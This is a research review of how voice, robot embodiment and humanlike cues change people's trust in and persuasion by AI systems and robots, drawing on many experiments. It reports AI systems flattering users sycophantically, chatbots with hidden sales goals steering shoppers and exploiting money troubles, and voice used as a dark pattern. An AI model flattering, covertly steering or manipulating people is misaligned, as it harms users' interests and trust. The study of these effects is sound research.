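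These results resemble those from text, where a chatbot's manner also affected belief in its answers more readily than it affected stated trust. Participants who found the system more humanlike trusted it more. Adding a voice did not measurably raise trust, but it made the system seem only slightly more humanlike, so any resulting gain in trust would have been hard to detect.

Because the answers stayed on the screen, the experiment tested adding speech to text, not replacing text with speech. It also did not compare right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether a voice makes errors harder to spot. Cohn and colleagues nevertheless recommend using a voice mainly when the model is likely to be right. Otherwise, they suggest making the voice sound uncertain.

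The pattern seems to hold across ages. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same variations with 1,530 American adults from four generations. According to a summary by Google Research, speech consistently made the system seem more humanlike and more accurate, while the use of "I" again had no general effect.

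### Whether a spoken recommendation sells better

Researchers in Amsterdam have compared spoken and written product recommendations several times, with conflicting results. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people scenarios in which an assistant recommended something. Participants found the recommendations most persuasive as text on a screen and worried most about security when a smart speaker delivered them.

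Ischen and colleagues had 450 Dutch adults ask an assistant for a pasta recipe in which five of the eleven ingredients were branded products. One group typed and read, another spoke and listened, and a third spoke and listened with an on-screen transcript. Participants rated the text assistant as more humanlike (4.2 out of 7) than voice alone (3.6) or voice with a transcript (3.8), contrary to what the researchers expected. People who found the assistant more humanlike also liked the brands more and were more willing to buy them.

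Ischen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic voice, a standard one from the Chrome browser in 2020, reminded people that they were dealing with a machine, while text left more to the imagination. However, the groups were not quite comparable. The researchers excluded several hundred people who had not heard the audio, had barely used the assistant or could not recall its recommendation. This left 203 people in the text group and 113 in the voice-only group, and the text group was clearly more familiar with virtual assistants. The analysis adjusted for familiarity but can't fully correct for other differences between people who managed to use the voice version and people who gave up.

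The experiment also tested whether speech distracts people from noticing a sales pitch. Talking seemed to take slightly more effort than typing, but people who made more effort were more likely to notice the pitch. This effect was tiny, and whether people spoke or typed made no direct difference to how many noticed.

Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, argue that the quality of the synthetic speech may explain the mixed results. They focused on prosody, the rhythm and emphasis of speech. For example, a speaker who has just named a camera will stress its price, because the price is new information. In their experiment, 212 people got a camera recommendation from a text assistant, a standard voice or a voice that stressed new information. The voice with this emphasis produced a better attitude towards the brand than the text did,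 apparently because it seemed more humanlike and more personal.

The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the older results in favour of text are out of date, since current synthetic voices sound much more natural than a browser's voice from 2020. But voice quality may not be the only factor. Ischen and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cho and colleagues in which a voice improved attitudes towards an assistant by making it seem more humanlike, for practical tasks but not for entertainment. Also, people who think better of a camera brand may not buy the camera.

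### Changing opinions by voice

Operators of systems that speak can also choose the voice. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a Brigham Young University study, put 4,300 people in phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their minds about a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave them male-sounding or female-sounding voices. On average, both kinds of voice were equally persuasive. Female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, but male-sounding voices were not.

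With human speakers, it is hard to separate the effect of how a voice sounds from the effect of what the speaker says, because men and women also tend to argue differently. Giving the system identical instructions for each voice largely solves this problem, but a listener who argues back more against a female-sounding voice will still get different replies. The experiment compares voices with each other, so it does not show whether a phone call persuades better than a typed chat.

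A 2026 test included both speech and text but was too small to compare them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid." The 24 participants in the audio group moved towards the model's position more than a control group that discussed an unrelated subject. This is evidence that a model can persuade through speech. But a comparison with the 32 people who discussed similar statements by typing could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be enormous for research on persuasion. The audio group also saw a transcript, and no audio clip could last longer than 30 seconds.

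Frantzi and colleagues provide better evidence that spoken conversations change opinions. Their 616 British participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and the rest only recorded their views. The researchers gave some versions of the model a position to hold, but did not tell any version to persuade participants.

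| GPT-4o's instructions | Change in opinion compared with people who only recorded their views |
|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| No position | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The largest shift is about a tenth of the scale, similar to the shifts in typed political conversations, although the topics and instructions differ too much for a close comparison. Argument seems to have mattered here too. GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, compared with 88% when it argued the opposite. It also responded more often to the reasons people had given for their views (85% against 52%). But it may have had more widely accepted arguments for one side, and participants may have felt social pressure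 to sound favourable to feminism.

Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy and found it in about nine out of ten conversations. When the model was sycophantic, people felt that it agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and considered it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. This is a weak test because so few conversations were free of sycophancy. The estimate is compatible with an effect of up to about half a point in either direction, which is more than the model's total effect when it had no position.

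### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Speech might matter more for attachment than for opinions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers told the engaging version to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to express its feelings, and the neutral version to be formal and keep its emotions in check.

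People used the voice versions for longer but came out slightly better on several measures when the researchers statistically held the amount of use constant:

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness compared with text (scale of 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence compared with text (1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
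| Problematic use compared with text (1 to 5) | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These differences are too small to matter much to any one person, and they faded among people who used the chatbot more each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more signs of compulsive use than heavy users of text.

Holding use constant may also make the voices look better than they are. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. If longer use causes some of this harm, and a voice leads people to use the chatbot longer, then holding use constant hides part of the harm the voice does. But lonely people may just talk more, since participants decided how long to continue. Some of the extra minutes also don't reflect heavier use, because listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it.

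The trial doesn't isolate the effect of speech either. The text group used ChatGPT with its default personality, while the chatbot in the two voice groups had special instructions that changed both its words and its tone. A fair comparison would give the text and voice versions the same personality. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across the trial could have come from the season or the holidays.

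Even so, the trial is evidence against the simple prediction that a warm voice makes people dependent, because at typical levels of use, people who had the engaging voice were no more dependent than those who used text. The relationship-seeking models in the British trial increased people's sadness when conversations ended, but that trial changed the models' behaviour much more strongly and measured attachment differently.

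### What should carry over from text

None of these experiments directly tests whether AI is as persuasive in speech as in typed text, so answering that requires some inference. In the contests with human experts, unrestricted AI replies averaged 294 words. Speaking a reply of that length would take almost two minutes at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. In the feminism experiment, the two sides together produced about 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or 126 words a minute. An AI writing 294-word replies would exceed that total in its fifth message.

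The AI's lead over human persuaders should therefore shrink in speech, since it disappeared in text once researchers limited the AI to a human's length and speed. Speech also helps the human debaters, who typed about 34 words a minute but could say more than four times as many.

A shop's spoken assistant could still do harm even with a smaller lead over debaters, because it does not have to outargue anyone. In the bookshop, much of the steering seems to have come from attaching warnings and flat descriptions to the other books, which takes few words. Five descriptions of 60 words each would take two minutes to read aloud, so a spoken assistant would probably name only one or two titles. Leaving a book out might then steer the customer more than any argument.

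Influence based on rapport is less certain to grow when systems speak. The Amsterdam result with fitting emphasis and the longer use of the engaging voice both suggest that it would. But warmth did not reliably make typed chatbots more persuasive, and a voice may not help with everything that builds rapport. *Text vs. Voice* (Iglesias and Packard, 2023) found that people prefer to disclose information to other people by voice but to AI in text, which they see as a machine's natural medium. Exchanging confidences made Moon's participants more willing to buy, but this may work less well with a spoken assistant if customers confide less in it.

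Attention could matter as much as rapport. Participants in experiments sit and listen, but other people may talk to an assistant while they cook or drive. In E.-J. Lee's experiment, people stopped being suspicious of a flattering computer when they had a second task to do. A voice could therefore be more persuasive in everyday use than in a laboratory. However, the Dutch participants who made more effort were more alert to selling.

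An experiment could separate these possibilities by having the same model argue the same case for ten minutes in four forms:

- long written replies, as in the existing experiments
- written replies limited to the number of words that speech allows
- the same short replies in a flat voice
- the same short replies in a lively voice

If the volume of text explains the AI's strength, long written replies should persuade better than all the others. If short replies persuade better aloud than in writing, the voice itself contributes, and comparing the flat and lively voices would show how much depends on expression. Adding human persuaders who speak would show how much of the AI's lead remains. To test the effect of divided attention, the researchers could give half the participants a simple manual task.

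### Deceptive design without a screen

Many dark patterns depend on a screen, such as a bright button for accepting an offer and a grey one for declining. A voice assistant has no buttons, but it can fail to mention that the customer may decline. It could name only one book and ask "Shall I order it?", hurry through the price, or sound hurt when she says no. *Listening to the Voices* (2024), a study of ethical problems in conversational interfaces, notes that researchers studying dark patterns have paid little attention to such interfaces.

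Most of the earlier work on voice systems considered what they say. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a study of synthetic female voices in Mandarin Chinese, treats the sound of the voice as a possible dark pattern. It draws on Dula and colleagues, who discuss voice as part of "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which a designer uses a system's humanlike features to influence people. It also cites a suggestion that voice fidelity, the quality of the synthetic speech, could be a dark pattern. For example, an assistant could read descriptions of sponsored books in a rich, natural voice and the others in a tinny one. This would be the spoken equivalent of the flat descriptions in the bookshop, even if all the descriptions were equally well written.

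Consent is also harder to obtain fairly by voice. A website can show its terms next to the button for customers to read at their own speed, but a spoken request has to be short enough to remember. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, who study spoken requests for permission to use personal data, note that it is still unclear how voice systems should tell people what happens to their data. They list the speed of the voice as one feature that might affect people's decisions.

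This kind of deception is hard to audit with the methods used for text. A transcript-based detector, like the one Jiang and colleagues trained on customer service chats, would miss bias towards a product if it was only in the voice. Auditors would need the recordings, which are harder to share because they contain more personal information. An operator could also choose a different voice for each product or customer, so an auditor who called once would hear only one.

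## Whether the findings hold for robots and other embodied systems

Suppose the bookshop replaces its chatbot with a robot. Researchers would call the robot "embodied", but that word covers three changes that could affect a shopper differently. The robot may look human, with a face and arms. It is physically present, standing next to her instead of appearing on her phone. It may also be able to act, for example by carrying a novel to the till. A cartoon assistant on a screen has only the humanlike appearance, while a self-driving car is present and can act but doesn't look human.

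### A humanlike appearance

A meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) statistically combined the results of 78 studies of humanlike robots, with about 6,000 participants in total. Humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. The features did not make robots seem safer or help people perform tasks better.

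According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and people start to dislike them. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* combined 49 studies with 3,556 people, but too few studies used very humanlike robots to test whether liking falls at that point. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021) found that the effect of humanlikeness on customers' intention to use a service robot depended on the robot's apparent gender and the type of service, such as looking after belongings.

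An experiment with a simulated self-driving car shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. A third group had the same car, but it was called Iris and a recorded female voice explained the features. The car looked the same either way, so the experiment tested humanlike cues in general rather than appearance.

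On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers measured how much each participant's heart rate changed and had students watch video of the participants and rate how startled they looked. Participants with Iris stayed calmer than those with the nameless self-driving car, by 0.68 standard deviations on the two measures combined. They also blamed the car less. Their stated trust, measured before the accident, was only about 0.3 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

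Waytz and colleagues treat calmness as a sign of trust, but a pleasant voice could also relax people without changing what they think of the car's driving. The measure doesn't show reliance either, since nobody had to decide during the accident whether to take back the wheel.

### Presence in the room

Researchers can separate the effect of a robot's presence from that of its appearance by showing people the same robot in the room or on a screen. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots on video or with animated characters. Robots were more persuasive, and people saw them more positively, when the robots were physically present. People responded the same way to robots on video as to animated characters. Li concludes that the difference comes from sharing a space with the robot, not from the robot having a physical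 body.

*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* reports an experiment in which people moved books with the help of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted it and cooperated with it readily in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was in the room.

The review counted the direction of effects and did not average their sizes, so a shop can't use it to estimate how much more a robot would sell than a tablet. It also predates robots that run on language models, and the first comparisons using such robots are less favourable to physical presence. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), people talked either to Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank, or to a chatbot, and then said how many hours they would volunteer to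 help someone. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. The robot scored slightly higher for empathy (about 25.5 on average, against 24.5), but the people who talked to it did not clearly offer more hours. With about 30 people per system, the study could have detected only a large difference. Some participants were annoyed because the conversation kept returning to the same points.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a virtual human with a voice alone. People trusted the voice slightly more (7.5 out of 10 versus 7.05). The difference may not be meaningful, but it fits Li's conclusion that a body on a screen adds little.

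Presence could also help get people's attention, which these comparisons don't measure. A robot at the shop door can address a customer who never asked for advice, but a chatbot on her phone usually can't until she opens it.

### Following a robot that has failed

A system that can act or guide people around a building can do physical harm, so its users have more reason to be careful. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested this with a mock fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 26 people to a conference room. For half of them it did the job badly, going into the wrong room and driving in circles (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). The corridor then filled with artificial smoke, and an alarm went off. When participants opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the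 back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered by.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong a few minutes before. With only 13 people in that group, the true rate among people who have seen the robot fail could be as low as about 75%, but even that would be remarkable.

In smaller follow-ups, an experimenter told some people that the robot had broken down, and the robot pointed others to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

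The same team had found the opposite in virtual environments, where people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people hand over responsibility to someone or something else. But some participants may not have felt in danger, and may have followed the robot out of politeness or to finish the study. A heart-rate monitor like the one in the driving simulator could have helped distinguish these explanations, because if fear explains the result, the most frightened people should have been the most obedient.

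The experiment also had no group directed to the back exit by a human guide or a plain sign, so we don't know how much of the obedience was due to the robot. People in an unfamiliar building might follow almost any confident instruction when an alarm is ringing.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested trust in a robot without an emergency. Participants visited a house with a home companion robot that either worked properly or behaved erratically, and the robot then made some odd requests. People who had seen it malfunction rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. More than half complied with requests such as pouring orange juice over a plant, according to *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017).

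The task did matter, for example whether its effects could be undone. This suggests people were thinking about the consequences and not simply obeying. They were also guests in a house that researchers had set up, and the plant did not belong to them.

People who haven't signed up for an experiment seem less compliant. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 individuals did, compared with 10 of 14 groups. In *Too good to be true* (2024), people turned down gifts from a robot because they suspected bad intentions. Twenty-one people stole its cookies and eight repeatedly pressed its power button, whereas nobody mistreated the human who stood in for it. When the robot told people to stop touching it, most were amused and carried on. This behaviour is hard to reconcile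 with the idea that people automatically apply the rules of politeness to machines.

### Newer experiments on following robots

Experiments from 2025 again found that people followed robots that were wrong. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students answered questions, heard a robot's view and could then change their answers. They disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases (84%), including 34 in which the robot was wrong. The students followed the robot more on difficult questions, which is sensible if the robot is usually better informed.

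Students with more experience of ChatGPT and similar systems were more likely to go along with the robot, including when it was wrong. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The students may have assumed that a talking robot was as accurate as the chatbot they used for homework. The robot's earlier confidence may also have influenced how students responded to it later. On questions where the robot argued for a wrong answer, students who had earlier heard it sound certain shifted about twice as far toward that answer as those who had heard it sound unsure. The researchers treat this effect as a hypothesis to test.

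In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a care robot contradicted what a family member remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot and to assume the family member had forgotten or overlooked something. Many followed it even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. It made no difference whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency.

People don't always follow robots, however. Psychologists have long studied conformity by having a group of actors give the same wrong answer and seeing whether the participant goes along with it. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites studies that replaced the actors with robots, only some of which found conformity. It also cites work in which people followed a robot's advice mainly when they thought the stakes were low. In the fire experiment, by contrast, people followed the robot even though their safety apparently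 depended on it.

There is even less evidence on persuasion by robots that run on language models. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) is an exploratory study in which participants thought the robot's gestures and voice were especially influential. Some also found it exhausting to talk to because it replied slowly and they couldn't interrupt it. Those are engineering problems, and a robot without them might do better. For now, these experiments support the older finding that people often defer to robots, but give little support to the claim that a robot in the room persuades more than a chatbot.

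### Performance, appearance and authority

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) tried to measure whether a robot's performance or its attributes affect trust more. Performance included characteristics such as reliability and false alarms, while attributes included characteristics such as personality, closeness and humanlikeness.

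| | Performance | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with trust | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Effect on trust in experiments, in standard deviations | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The correlations make attributes look irrelevant, but the experiments don't. Experiments are the better guide to cause and effect, and in those the lead of performance rests on only two studies. The attributes also include much more than looks. Performance probably does matter more, since McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, also found that experiments on a robot's performance were the most likely to improve trust. (Their "vulnerability" means the risk a person takes by trusting a robot, not consumer vulnerability.)

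Nearly all the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust with a questionnaire after a single interaction. In the experiments by Robinette's and Salem's teams, a robot's failures had little or no effect on whether people followed it. A robot's performance can therefore be the main influence on how much people say they trust it without having much effect on whether they follow it.

The 2011 analysis found that users' characteristics had almost no effect on trust, but it drew on few studies. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found that some user characteristics did affect trust. Any research on which customers a robot might exploit would have to start from differences like these.

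A robot's role also affects its influence. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the robot Pepper suggest answers to difficult memory and attention tasks. Pepper ran the experiment for half of the 32 participants, while a human ran it for the rest and introduced Pepper as a helper. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the helper was about 60% persuasive, while the robot in charge persuaded around 25% of men and 45% of women. Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for agreeing than when it threatened to take money away.

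The researchers suggest that people did not accept a robot as a legitimate authority. A simpler explanation is that participants in the helper version had met a human who vouched for the robot, while those in the other version walked into a room with no one else there and were visibly uneasy. The figures for men and women each come from few people, so the gap between them could easily be chance.

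This seems to contradict Robinette's team, who suggested that their guide robot had become an authority figure. But a robot labelled as an emergency guide has an obvious reason to give directions during a fire, while Pepper had no obvious reason to be in charge of a memory test. The result suggests that in a shop, a helpful assistant with a hidden sales goal would be more effective than a bossy one and would give customers less reason to be suspicious.

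### The findings from screens, one by one

| Finding with text or on screens | Robots and automated vehicles |
|---|---|
| Humanlike cues do not reliably raise stated trust | Mixed: no clear rise with Iris, but a moderate one in pooled experiments on robots' attributes |
| What people say about a system and what they do often differ | Holds: faults lowered ratings but hardly changed compliance |
| People who notice errors become more careful | Reverses in the mock fire, where everyone still followed |
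| A confident manner makes wrong answers more convincing | Tentative support from the high-school students |
| AI persuades better than human experts, mainly by writing more | Untested in these experiments |
| A hidden sales goal steers choices, and "Sponsored" labels barely help | Untested in these experiments |
| Companions keep people talking when they try to leave | Untested in these experiments |
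| Chatbots with a sales goal exploit customers' money troubles | Untested in these experiments |

The mismatch between how people rate a system and how they behave is the finding that holds up best for robots, and it occurs in both directions. Salem's participants thought less of the faulty robot but still did what it asked. In the typed experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice. Goldie Nejat, of the Pepper experiment, describes something similar among older adults, who do everything a robot asks and then say it isn't for them.

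The reversal after errors matters most for safety, but it is also the least well supported. In the quiz experiment with Claude, people learned from repeated errors on questions where they often knew the answer. People in the mock fire saw the robot fail once at a different task, had seconds to decide and didn't know the building. The reversal may therefore have nothing to do with the robot's physical presence. A researcher could test this by repeating the mock fire in the same building with a tablet giving the instructions instead of the robot.

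Of the untested findings, AI's lead over human persuaders seems the least likely to carry over, because a robot has to speak. Steering customers toward particular products seems more likely to carry over, because a robot could do it without winning an argument. A shop robot could walk a customer to one shelf rather than another, or hand her a sponsored novel that she would have to put back to refuse.

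### Novelty, sample sizes and missing purchases

Most participants had probably never dealt with a social robot. Saunderson thinks this may have contributed to the distrust of Pepper, but it could also explain why people humoured the robot in Salem's house. If Heyselaar is right that social responses to machines fade as people get used to them, a shop's regular customers will react differently from people meeting a robot for the first time. The experiments above can't show how their reactions would differ because, unlike the chatbot trials, they didn't follow anyone for weeks.

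Some of the robots were also less capable than they looked. For example, a hidden researcher controlled the one in the mock fire. This is a reasonable way to give everyone the same experience, but it tests how people respond to a machine with human judgment behind it. A real system can be very different, like the slow, repetitive robots in the newer studies.

Small samples add to these problems. The Pepper experiment had 16 people in each group, so a comparison of averages could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Most effects of on-screen humanlike cues are far smaller.

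*From Metrics to Meaning* (2026), a field experiment on retail robots, cites trials of robots in bakeries, a department store and a shopping mall, where a remote-controlled robot sold toothbrushes. Sales figures from such trials can show whether a robot is good for business, but to measure steering, a shop would have to choose at random which product the robot promotes, as Salvi and colleagues did with books. None of the robot experiments above did this or recorded what people bought with their own money. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of customers who choose the promoted product would take about 290 customers with a robot that promotes it and 290 with a neutral robot. A busy shop could reach that many customers in total in a few days, but it would also have to agree to publish the result.
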